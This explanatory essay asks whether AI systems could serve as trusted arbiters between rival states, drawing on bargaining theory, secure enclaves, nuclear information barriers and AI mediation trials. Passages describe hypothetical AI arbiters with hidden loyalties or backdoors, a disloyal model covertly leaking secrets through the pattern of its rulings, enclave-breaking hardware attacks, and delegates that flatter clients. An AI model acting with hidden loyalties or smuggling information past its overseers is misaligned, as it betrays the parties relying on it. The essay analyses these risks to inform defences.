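# Could the first transformative AI systems serve as neutral arbiters between rival states?

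## Why rival states might want an AI arbiter

An AI arbiter is an AI system that two rival states both rely on to establish facts, propose terms, rule on disputes or enforce an agreement between them. Interest in the idea comes mostly from people who expect AI to become transformative, meaning powerful enough to change the economy and the balance of power between states as much as the industrial revolution did, and possibly faster. They hope such a system could help rivals such as the United States and China keep agreements they could not keep by themselves.

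Suppose two states agree not to train AI models above a certain size, but each suspects the other of cheating. To check, inspectors would have to enter the data centres and examine what the chips are computing. Neither state will allow this, because the same buildings hold valuable algorithms, training data and perhaps military work. The agreement may then collapse even if both states are keeping to it.

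This problem predates AI. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a state that might arm in secret and a rival that wants to monitor it. Inspections must reveal enough that cheating would probably be detected, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack using what it has learned. In some cases, no level of inspection meets both conditions. One of the paper's cases is Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies, used to Iraqi concealment, continued to presume that the programmes existed, and the United States invaded in 2003.

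Rivals sometimes overcome this problem. Late in the Cold War, the superpowers accepted inspections where they thought little else would be revealed, and a 2026 book by Vaynman argues that changes of leadership and social unrest can make agreements possible. AI looks like a hard case, though. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's conventional forces, whereas checking limits on a large AI model would probably require disclosing its algorithms, training data and planned uses.

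Coe and Vaynman's model also has a more hopeful result. If inspection gave the inspecting state no military advantage at all, the two sides could always strike a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because they could turn up the monitoring until cheating was hopeless. This is the opening for an AI arbiter. A system that examined everything in both countries' data centres, reported only whether each had kept to the limit and deleted the rest would come close to inspection without the military advantage. It would be a trusted third party: someone, or something, to whom rivals give private information because each believes it will neither leak the information nor favour the other. (Human inspectors and monitoring devices can do part of this work too.)

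### Why states fight over things they could divide

Failed arms control is one case of a broader puzzle that Fearon (1995) described in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. States go to war even though war destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would have done better to agree at the start on whatever settlement they eventually reach.

Suppose two states dispute a piece of territory worth 100, and one has an 80% chance of winning a war that would cost each side 10. The stronger state can expect 70 from fighting (80 minus 10), so it will refuse any offer below that. The weaker state can expect 10 (20 minus 10), so it will give up as much as 90 to avoid a war. Any split that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90 leaves both better off than fighting. In Fearon's notation, with the prize scaled to 1, this bargaining range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, where *p*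 is one state's chance of winning, *c*<sub>A</sub> is its cost of war and *c*<sub>B</sub> is its rival's. The width of the range is the sum of the two costs, here 20, which is what the states save by staying at peace. This assumes that leaders do not like gambling on war, and that they can divide the prize or make up the difference with side payments. Fearon thinks most disputes between states come close enough to meeting these assumptions.

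Fearon found two explanations convincing for why rational leaders go to war, and one is that each side has private information it has reason to misrepresent. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and war would inflict losses of 10 on each. The weaker state knows its army is better than it looks and puts its chance of winning at 50%, while its rival puts its own at 80%. The weaker state expects 40 from a war, so it will concede no more than 60. The stronger state expects 70 and will accept no less, so no settlement satisfies both. The weaker state can't easily correct its rival's estimate by saying its army is good, because a state with a bad army would say the same. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted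 "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

Sometimes a state cannot convince a rival of its strength without revealing its military plans. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, and they refused to make real compromises over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its own army had improved, but to convince the Russians it would have had to explain how it planned to win, which might have ruined the plan.

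Fearon's other explanation is the commitment problem, in which two parties would both gain from a deal but cannot make it because nobody would stop one of them from breaking it later. He gives the example of two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on a truce, even though neither is hiding anything from the other.

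Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the main varieties of this problem all arise from a large, rapid shift of power. Suppose the rival of the state with the 80% chance is catching up, so that from next year a war would be an even contest. Suppose too that the prize yields 100 every year and that a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it, which is how Powell counts the losses from fighting.

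- If the stronger state fights now, it can expect 80% of the remaining 80, or 64 a year from then on.
- If it waits, its rival will be able to expect 40 a year from a war and will demand at least that much, which leaves 60.

The rising state could promise today to settle for 30 a year for ever. Both states would then do better than by fighting now, when the rising state can expect only 16 a year from war. But next year it could get 40 by force, so the declining state can't rely on the promise. The rising state could also hand over the whole prize until then, but if the declining state is patient, one good year does not make up for a worse peace ever after. With these costs of war, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough to make a sufficiently patient declining state fight. As Fearon stressed, it may fight even if it expects no later attack, because of the peace it would otherwise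 have to accept.

Powell's mechanism also covers bargaining over things that confer power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. AI capability seems to be one of them, since a state that yields ground on it this year may have a weaker position in all its other bargaining next year, though how much weaker is disputed. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a state disarm a rival whose nuclear forces are well protected, or shield itself from them. If he is right, a lead in AI would give only limited leverage over a nuclear power, and the commitment problem between Washington and Beijing would be milder than it appears. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection, notes that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, and a government that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent might still strike first.

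Other scholars have found gaps in the theory. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, so explaining why a particular dispute ended in fighting is rather like explaining a coin toss. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, objected that the explanation based on shifting power leaves out how fighting solves the commitment problem. Powell doubted that private information explains long wars well, because after a few years the fighters know each other well. He also thought it fits 1939 badly, because Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about what Hitler wanted. Better facts from an arbiter can therefore help two rivals reach a deal, but they can also convince one of them that it faces an opponent it would rather fight than satisfy. Such an arbiter would also do little about leaders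 who are irrational or who leave their citizens to bear the costs of war, two cases Fearon set aside.

### What human arbitrators can do

States already hand some of their disputes to outsiders. International law lets them choose how, and Baripedia's *Peaceful settlement of international disputes* separates political means, such as mediation, conciliation and investigation, from arbitration and courts. In an arbitration, the two states typically agree on the question and the rules, each names one or more arbitrators, a neutral person takes the chair, and both promise in advance to accept the award. A standing court already has judges and a procedure, but it also needs the states' consent. The International Court of Justice's *The Court at a glance* explains that the Court cannot take up a dispute on its own initiative or investigate sovereign states as it chooses. The states involved must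 have accepted its jurisdiction, for instance by a special agreement to submit a particular dispute. Consent given in advance does not guarantee compliance. The United States did not comply with the Court's 1986 judgment in favour of Nicaragua, and China rejected the 2016 arbitral award on the South China Sea.

An AI arbiter would have whatever access and powers both rivals chose to give it, which could be limited or extensive.

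### Four jobs, in rising order of trust

The least demanding job is finding facts. For the training limit, the arbiter would go through records from both sides' data centres and determine whether either state had exceeded the limit. This is verification, or checking that a party to an agreement is doing what it promised. Each state has to believe that the answer is honest and that its secrets stay inside the system, but it keeps its freedom to act and can check the answer against reports from its own spies and satellites. In 1904, a fact-finder that both governments trusted might have told the Russians the odds without revealing the Japanese plan.

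Mediating terms requires more trust, because the arbiter needs to know how little each side would accept. In the example with a prize of 100, it would learn the figures 70 and 90, see that a deal is possible and propose something in between, perhaps 80, which either state could reject. If the mediator leaked that the weaker state would concede up to 90, the stronger state could hold out for 89 and take nearly all the gain from peace. A biased mediator could favour the stronger state without leaking anything, by proposing 88 every time. The weaker state, knowing only its own figure, could not tell that a more even split was available. Both states would also have reason to lie to the mediator about their limits, as they do to each other, so a mediator that can check their claims against evidence should do much better than one that cannot.

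A state that agrees to accept an arbiter's rulings gives up the freedom to reject them before it knows what they will be. For example, two states might agree to limit the compute used to train an AI model. One of them then trains a model to just under the limit and improves it with months of further training, or splits one very large training run between two sites. The text may not settle whether that state broke the agreement, even if both sides know all the facts. The arbiter has to interpret the agreement, and both states have to trust its judgement in cases that nobody foresaw when they signed.

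Enforcement is the most far-reaching role an arbiter could take. Good fact-finding can deter cheating by itself while each state can punish the other, but after a large shift of power the weaker state may know about a violation and be unable to respond. An enforcing arbiter would therefore need control over something a violator cannot easily do without. That could be money in escrow, a switch that disables AI chips (Miles Brundage discusses remote deactivation in the collection by Kreps and colleagues), or, in the most ambitious versions, weapons. The rising state's promise to settle for 30 a year would then be credible, because it would no longer gain by breaking it. Some forecasters think AI could bind rivals in this way more reliably than any human institution has. But an enforcer strong enough to hold a great power to its word could also do it serious harm, and a state that discovers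 the enforcer favours its rival may be unable to take that power back.

### Who would build the arbiter, and who could check it

Even for the lesser jobs, the rivals would need a system both could accept, and one of them will probably have built it. The United States and China together accounted for more than 70% of global AI investment in 2025 and 80% of breakthrough research, according to *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, a 2026 opinion essay from the Asia Research Institute. The first systems able to arbitrate are therefore likely to come from American or Chinese companies, each subject to its own country's laws and open to pressure from its government.

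The builder could offer to let the other side examine the system, but at present this would not settle much. The other side needs to know about the system's alignment, the degree to which it pursues the goals it is supposed to pursue, including when nobody is watching. For an arbiter, the most important of those goals is to treat both states fairly. The builder can hand over the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the system behaves, but a large model has many billions of them, and no one can yet read them and say reliably whom the system would favour in a crisis. Fearon's chapter in the 2025 collection cites a related worry, that the head of an AI project or of a government could create an AI workforce with hard-to-detect loyalties to one person. An arbiter with a hidden loyalty to one state might report correctly for years and go wrong only in the dispute that mattered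 most. The state that did not build it would be in roughly the same position as Berlin in July 1914, with an assurance that might well be sincere but that a dishonest government would have given in the same words.

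## How an AI could rule on secrets without revealing them

A rival state would want assurance that an AI arbiter is fair and that it does not leak secrets. Engineers have made much more progress on preventing leaks. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Trusted Capable Model Environment, a sealed computer in which an AI model acts as the trusted third party. The model reads private data from several parties and releases only an answer of a kind they agreed on beforehand.

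Their simplest example is an old puzzle from cryptography. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without telling each other how much they own. They agree on a model, a prompt asking which of two figures is larger, the input each may submit (one whole number), and the output allowed (the word "first" or "second"). Each enters a figure, the model answers, and the machine erases everything.

### The design, step by step

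Two states that want to check a limit on AI training could use the same procedure:

1. The governments agree on a model, a prompt that contains the text of the limit, the form in which each will submit its records, and four permitted answers: both states complied, only the first exceeded the limit, only the second did, or both did.
2. Each government encrypts its data-centre records and sends them to the machine, which decrypts them inside.
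3. The model reads both sets of records and picks an answer. In the paper's notation it computes *y* = *F*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, ..., *x*<sub>n</sub>), where each *x* is one party's private data, *F* is the function the parties agreed on and *y* is the ruling. Here *n* is 2.
4. A filter checks that the output is one of the four answers and releases it to both governments.
5. The machine erases the records and everything the model worked out from them.

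Shumailov and colleagues say this requires three properties. The model must keep no state, so that it cannot leak information from one case during the next or let an old case affect a later ruling. Information must flow only along routes that the parties have fixed and can verify. And the model must be trustworthy and capable of the task. In January 2025, they judged all three only partially achievable. They illustrate full success with an imagined model built as a physical chip. The parties would X-ray the chip and compare it with its blueprints, put it inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and switch it off between cases to erase its memory.

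Forgetting is awkward for an arbiter, though. A state that spread one very large training run over six months might look innocent in every month's records, so the model would have to read all six months again each time. The state could then quietly edit January's records before submitting them again in June. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, who built the first working version of the design, have a feature that would help. Their machine signs a hash of each input, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and the fingerprint can be kept after the data have gone. If the January records came back with a few lines missing, the fingerprints would not match. (They would match if the records had been false from the start, which is a problem for devices that monitor data centres.)

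The requirement that the model be trustworthy is the hardest for rival states to meet. The design assumes that somebody has already vetted the model and found it free of known vulnerabilities and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behaviour when a particular input appears. That seems reasonable for the uses the paper describes, such as two research groups finding out whether they are working on the same problem, or a landlord's cameras that report only serious damage. For two great powers, whether the model can be trusted would be much of the disagreement. An intelligence service that wanted to corrupt the arbiter would use a backdoor nobody else knew of, and the rulings would then be compromised even if every other safeguard worked as intended. Alignment audits, which look for hidden goals or loyalties in an AI system, might one day do the vetting, but the design itself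 offers no way to do it.

### What four answers can give away

A choice among four answers carries at most log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the arbiter rules once a day for a year, its rulings carry at most 730 bits, or about 91 characters of plain text, while the records it reads might fill many hard drives. Even if the model secretly worked for one side and had access to everything in the other side's data centres, its rulings could pass on no more than those 730 bits.

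That is a small leak, but 49 bits are enough to identify one square metre of the Earth's surface. A disloyal model could in principle reveal the location of a hidden facility in 25 rulings to anyone who knew the code. It would have to give a string of strange answers to do so, and two complying states would presumably notice if the arbiter accused one of them one day and the other the next.

The calculation counts only the answers, so the parties would have to close every other channel. If a ruling could come at any minute of the day, the choice of minute would carry another 10 bits, five times as many as the ruling itself. Duddu and He deal with this by making the model produce the same amount of text every time and then cutting off the padding. If the machine sometimes fails to rule, its silence serves as a fifth answer, which raises the yearly ceiling to about 850 bits.

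Some bits are also far more useful to a rival than others. A state that could choose the questions would need only 20 yes-or-no answers to find any number up to a million, such as how many advanced chips its rival owns. Fixing the prompt in the agreement is therefore safer than letting each side ask what it likes.

Capping the information a model can release doesn't prevent biased rulings. Suppose both states have kept to the agreed limit, but the model answers that the second state exceeded it. This false ruling takes 2 bits, just as a true one would, so it passes the same filter, and it could end the agreement. The accused state will know the ruling is wrong but can't prove this to its rival without opening the records it wanted to hide. If the model instead clears a state that cheated, the other state may never find out.

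Governments will want reasons for rulings that matter, especially where the arbiter has to interpret the agreement as well as count. But written reasons can leak far more information than the rulings themselves. A page of 3,000 characters can carry up to 24,000 bits, as much as 33 years of daily rulings with four possible outcomes, and no simple filter can tell whether an explanation contains a secret.

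Duddu and He tested how well an AI model keeps secrets when it answers in free text. They gave three small open models private documents in which certain names, places and dates were secret, and attacked the models with questions meant to extract them. Without safeguards, two of the models revealed a secret every time and the third did so 57% of the time. The researchers then trained the models to resist such questions and added another model that checked each answer and rewrote it if necessary. Word-for-word leaks fell to about 1%, and leaks of any kind, including hints and paraphrases, fell to 1–3%.

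These are good results for a first attempt, but a rival that could ask a thousand such questions would still expect 10 to 30 leaks. The true rate is probably higher, since the experiment counted only secrets that an automatic detector marked. The safeguards can also make the model worse at its job. In a task that required finding what several private collections had in common, one model's score fell from 0.78 to 0.64 out of 1, although the other two models' scores barely fell.

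### Why cryptography alone is not enough

Cryptographers already have ways to do without a trusted third party, and these offer stronger guarantees than an AI arbiter would. In secure multi-party computation, the parties write their question as a circuit of simple logical steps and compute it together on scrambled data, so nobody sees anyone else's figures. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces others that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. Both methods rely on mathematical problems that experts believe are hard or, in some versions of multi-party computation, on the assumption that the parties will not all collude. An AI arbiter's privacy and accuracy depend partly on the model behaving well, which Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge is a weaker, "heuristic" guarantee.

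Where cryptography can answer a question, the two states should use it. A state could prove, for example, that the computing hours in its sealed records add up to less than the limit, without anyone having to trust an AI model. But someone has to be able to write the question as a circuit, and larger circuits take more computation. This is easy for "is the total below the limit?" and very hard for "were those months of further training part of the same run?" The second question depends on documents, context and what the parties meant, and Shumailov and colleagues argue that only a capable model can answer such questions privately.

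Another option is to run the AI model under multi-party computation, which would combine the model's flexibility with the cryptographers' guarantee of privacy. Duddu and He cite a system that does this for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The system takes about five minutes to produce each token (a word or piece of a word), so a model that reasoned for 10,000 tokens before ruling would need about five weeks. Running a model in protected hardware instead slows it by less than 7%.

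The two approaches can also be used for different parts of the work. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, to check solutions to a puzzle in which no two connected points may share a colour. It was right only 35% of the time and recognised just 14% of the correct solutions, but it did better when asked to write a program to do the checking. Current models are far stronger, so these scores are a poor guide to their accuracy. It still makes sense to leave the calculations to ordinary code, which both states can read, and to use the model for what code cannot do.

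### Secure enclaves and attestation

Both states would need to know that the machine is running the agreed model and that nobody is reading its memory. The usual tool is a secure enclave, a part of a chip designed to run a program that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works. The manufacturer puts unique secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt the program's data in main memory. When the enclave stops, the chip destroys that key, which leaves the encrypted data unreadable.

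The enclave then has to show exactly which program or model it is running, using a cryptographic proof from a chip, called attestation. The machine hashes each layer of software as it loads, and the chip signs all the hashes together with a random number that the other party has just supplied, so that nobody can replay an old proof. Each state builds the same software from public source code, computes the hashes for itself, and sends in its secrets only if every hash matches. Attestation takes little time. In Duddu and He's version, hashing a model's weights took about a minute and had to happen only once, while the proofs for each answer added less than 0.2% to the running time.

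Friendly governments already pool data this way. The Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a British-American system for cancer statistics. Each country's agency runs approved queries behind its own firewall. An enclave that both agencies can check then decrypts the two totals and adds them, so neither agency sees the other's figures. The system also adds a little random noise to each result and hides any result below five.

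The graphics chips (GPUs) that run large AI models are catching up with this, but gaps remain. Shumailov and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Nvidia's enclaves did not keep data confidential in the GPU's own memory or guarantee that it would be erased afterwards, so a careful operator would have to cut the power between cases. *CloakLM* (2026) notes that Nvidia's newer chips still only control access to that memory and do not encrypt it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that one enclave can now span several GPUs with encrypted links between them. The largest models need this because they do not fit on one GPU. But *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that attestation does not yet cover the software that manages those links or the tables that route data across them.

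### Who holds the machine, and who made it

Since 2025 researchers have repeatedly defeated enclaves by tampering with the hardware around the chip. A team at KU Leuven did it with a home-made module that cost less than 50 euros, and concluded that software fixes for an earlier attack had left the underlying design exposed. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, discusses this attack and two others, one of which works against the latest enclaves from Intel, AMD and Nvidia and makes their attestations worthless. All three require physical access to the machine, which Schneier says is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against.

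*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope, and that Intel says it cannot fix its current chips with an update. Much of the research on AI models in enclaves also excludes these attacks, including *PAL\*M* (2026), a design for attesting facts about large models. In response, more users now verify where a machine is located, so that they can refuse to send secrets to one outside a secure building.

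That is good enough for a company that rents computers from a large cloud provider, since the provider has guards and little reason to attack its customers. Between rival states, the arbiter's secrecy depends on who controls the building. The United States could open up a machine in Virginia, and China could open up one in Shenzhen. The machine would probably have to sit in a third country or in a room that both sides guard, under cameras that both sides watch. Shumailov and colleagues also suggest a neutral host, but note that there is no established standard for who that would be.

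Moving the machine does not change who made its chips. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, and Trask and colleagues write that an enclave's guarantee fails if the computer's operator and the chip's manufacturer collude. The lowest layers of software on the chip are closed, so users have to trust the manufacturer's account of them. Anybody who obtained the manufacturer's certification keys could also certify a chip that protected nothing. Trask and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the closed layers are identical for every customer, so the operator cannot single out a victim. This protects a state against the operator, but not against the manufacturer or a secret order to the manufacturer from its government.

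A company like Google can reasonably assume that Intel is not plotting against it. China would find that hard to assume about Intel, and the United States would have the same objection to an enclave made in China. If one machine of each kind ran the same model on the same records, a false ruling by one would differ from the other's ruling, provided that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. But both machines would hold the secrets, so a leak from either would expose them.

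### Measuring devices for nuclear weapons

Arms control experts have worked on a version of this problem since the 1990s. An inspector can confirm that a sealed container holds part of a nuclear weapon by measuring the radiation coming from it, but the full measurement would reveal details of the weapon's design. Their solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only whether the object passed. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues), a paper by American and Russian weapons scientists, describes two requirements that also apply to an AI arbiter. The device must release nothing classified, and the inspectors must still be able to believe the result.

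The AVNG device came out of an initiative that ran from 1996 to 2002. According to Smith's *AVNG*, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency all took part in the initial design, the United States paid for the final system, and a Russian weapons institute built it. *Testing the AVNG* lists the three facts the device displayed as red or green lights: whether plutonium was present, whether there was more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether its mix of isotopes was below a set ratio. The lights therefore revealed at most 3 bits of information about each container.

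The AVNG's three lights prove little to a side that didn't build it, so the designers gave it two modes. In the open mode, it measured unclassified plutonium and displayed everything its detectors recorded, so observers could see that it was working properly. In the secure mode, it showed only the lights. According to *AVNG system demonstration*, the Russian institute showed both modes to a joint audience at Sarov in June 2009. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* describes an earlier American demonstration for Russian visitors. The visitors picked the plutonium sample for a repeat measurement, saw the system shut itself down when someone tried to breach the barrier, and then examined the equipment up close.

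Britain and Norway shared the work more evenly. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) reports that from 2007 they designed an information barrier together and each built a working copy. The device used ordinary commercial components so that inspectors could easily spot changes. It showed one red or green light and then deleted its data. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module and take the removed one away to examine. Afterwards they could check every module except the one that had processed the data. In a 2009 exercise with a mock weapon, Norway played the nuclear power and Britain sent the inspectors.

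A harder exercise in 2010 went less well. This time Britain was the host, at a real nuclear weapons establishment, and its team put security first, giving the Norwegian inspectors no plans of the building and refusing to discuss how the weapon containers were made. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the inspectors began to wonder whether the host could "spoof" the measurement, and that they never settled on a way to inspect the site. The device later performed well enough on real plutonium in the laboratory, but in 2015 the two governments were still working out how to interpret its light when they did not already know what was in the container. Hoibraten (2011) remarked in slides on the project that an information barrier is only as good as the parties' trust in it.

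These projects suggest that rivals come to trust a device by helping to design it, taking spare parts home and testing it on objects they already understand. The builders of an AI arbiter could copy much of this. The two states could choose the software together, draw chips at random from a large batch and take some of them apart, and try the arbiter on invented disputes whose right answers both know. But the British and Norwegian engineers kept their device as simple as they could so that both sides could understand it completely, and nobody can understand a large AI model that well. Testing on known cases is also less reliable for an AI system than for a radiation detector. A detector that measures known plutonium correctly will very probably measure unknown plutonium correctly, but a model with a backdoor could pass every practice case and still rule wrongly in a real dispute.

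The American-Russian initiative took thirteen years to reach the demonstration at Sarov, and the British-Norwegian device was still unfinished after eight, even though Britain and Norway were allies. Each project was designing only a box with one to three lights. Neither had a treaty waiting for it, and governments in a hurry could probably go much faster.

### Trials with real models

The closest thing to a working AI version comes from safety testing. An AI company wants to keep its model's weights secret, and an outside tester wants to keep the test questions secret, because a model that has trained on them can score well without being safe. In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, worked with the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic to try to keep both secret.

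*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a deliberately modest pilot. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret weights, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret tests. A researcher wrote the test program using dummy versions of both, each organisation reviewed and approved it, and an enclave on an Nvidia chip ran it and shut down. This took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data and running the program took only 71 seconds of that. The participants, who were cooperating on a toy example, spent the rest of the time writing the program and agreeing to it.

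In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first trial with real secrets on both sides. An auditing institute called AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished questions from MLCommons, a group that produces AI benchmarks, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran a test with its own questions. The testers never saw Google's weights, and Google never saw the questions or the model's responses. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* calls this the central milestone that the 2024 pilot had not reached.

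The trial also had to handle secret code, which an arbiter built by a private company would probably contain. Trask and colleagues propose that each side may hide parts of its program if the enclave certifies that those parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out. A reader could then be confident that the hidden code was not stealing anything, even without knowing what the code did. In practice, rebuilding Gemini's software to fit the list was too much work, and AVERI agreed to go ahead with some code it could not inspect. Outsiders could not fully reproduce the operating system from its source either, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

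AVERI therefore had to trust Google in several places, which was reasonable when the worst outcome was that some test questions would leak. A government handing over records from its military data centres would be much less willing to accept code it could not read and a proof checked by the other side. Also, only the party hosting the enclave can switch it off. A shutdown is a nuisance in a safety test, but a state that expected to lose a ruling might use one deliberately. The trial ran a small model on a single GPU, and Trask and colleagues name protected clusters large enough for the biggest models as their next milestone.

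### Open weights or secret weights

An attestation can show that a machine is running the weights with a particular hash, but a state that has never seen those weights can't learn from the hash how the model behaves. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that an arbiter in an enclave would in practice have to be an open model on open-source software, because full attestation of anything else is impractical or even impossible. If the weights are open, each government can download them, compute the hash, test the model for as long as it likes and search it for backdoors with its own tools.

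However, companies keep the weights of most of the strongest models secret because they are very expensive to produce and because, as Trask and colleagues point out, some of what these models can do is dangerous. Two states that insisted on open weights would probably have to accept a less capable arbiter, which might be adequate for checking records but much less so for resolving a subtle dispute about what an agreement means.

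Open weights also let a party test its submissions in advance. A state that had exceeded the training limit could run thousands of versions of its records through its own copy of the arbiter, changing the order, labels and accompanying explanation until the model judged one compliant. Shumailov and colleagues raise this danger and say that open models may therefore not be the better choice. Duddu and He's experiments show how much a determined attacker can achieve against an undefended model, though they measured leaked secrets, not false rulings. Their defences held up fairly well even against attackers who knew how the defences worked, so the problem may be manageable.

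Keeping the model secret is a poor way to stop states from practising on it, because whoever built it always has a copy. If an American company supplied the arbiter and kept the weights to itself, Washington might be able to practise on it while Beijing could not. With open weights, both could practise. Both could also look for tricks that work on the model and insist on repairs before signing, although they would have to vet the new model after every repair. Rivals would probably find it easier to accept a weakness that both can find than one that only the builder can.

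As a compromise, the company could give its weights to the rival government alone, but this would hand over one of its most valuable assets and perhaps a military one. Or the rival could test the secret model inside an enclave, as AVERI did with Gemini, but it would learn only how the model behaves in the cases its testers thought to try. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a public model both sides accept could examine the private model or its code inside the enclave and report whether it found anything wrong. They call this a soft guarantee. It would be even weaker for an arbiter, because the public model would have to find hidden loyalties that people cannot yet find reliably.

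## Whether AI systems can do an arbiter's work

A sealed machine may keep both states' secrets, but the quality of its rulings will depend on the model inside it. Researchers and companies have tested AI systems as mediators and judges, mostly with volunteers, invented criminal cases and commercial contracts. Rival governments would be harder to arbitrate between because they have far more at stake than the parties in those tests and can use their intelligence services to mislead the arbiter.

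In *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, the research organisation Forethought describes how AI might negotiate, arbitrate and monitor agreements, and estimates how hard each would be. It considers all three possible in some form, but thinks the versions states would need are not yet feasible.

### Mediating

The best-known test of AI mediation used the Habermas Machine, a system Google DeepMind built to help small groups find common ground on political questions. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would come to agree if they debated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

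In a typical session, five people each wrote a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements from these paragraphs, a second predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and a simulated election based on these predictions decided which drafts to show. The participants ranked the drafts they saw, criticised the winner in private and received a revised version. Mediators call this caucusing, where the mediator talks to each party alone and then proposes something that all of them might accept. Diplomats do much the same when they shuttle between two delegations.

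To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received some training and a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were somewhat longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. This is a modest lead over amateurs, but the machine ran on Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, and a newer one with the same special training would probably do better.

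The sessions also changed people's minds, bringing groups closer to agreement. The gap between the larger and smaller sides of a question widened by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not change when people only read each other's opinions. Groups converged similarly in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so caucusing may explain the effect more than AI does.

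These participants had little reason to hide what they thought, and agreeing had no consequences for them. Tessler and colleagues note that the machine does not check facts and that the process needs people who take part in good faith. They also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Opinion shifted on asylum and on the size of the prison population but not on Brexit, which is probably the closest of the nine topics to an entrenched dispute between states. Still, much of diplomacy consists of finding words that two delegations can both sign, and the machine's ability to do this might well carry over.

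*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later essay on the same system, says that researchers have speculated a great deal about AI in deliberation but done relatively little to measure whether it works.

In a negotiation, an AI must also deal with conflicting interests. In Forethought's design, each side briefs its own AI delegate, and a neutral AI mediator takes private information from both delegates and searches for deals that both sides would like. Forethought says that the security needed for high-stakes negotiations does not exist yet, and that nobody knows how to make a delegate reliably serve its client's real interests instead of flattering the client, which is an easier way to please them. It suggests practising on low-stakes questions, such as where to set an office thermostat.

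### Ruling

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which handles private commercial disputes, launched an AI arbitrator for the construction industry. According to its page *AI Arbitrator*, the tool takes only two-party cases that rest entirely on documents. The AI summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties correct the summaries. The AI then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises and issues. The parties never see the AI's analysis or its draft. The Association trained the tool on more than 1,500 past construction awards, according to *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution*.

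The law firm Quinn Emanuel, in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), reported that the tool had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both parties must agree to use it. The American Arbitration Association now reports early results of 20–25% less time and at least 35% lower cost. Construction firms will care about those savings, but two rival states would care much more about whether the drafts were right. They would also have even more trouble agreeing to use the tool.

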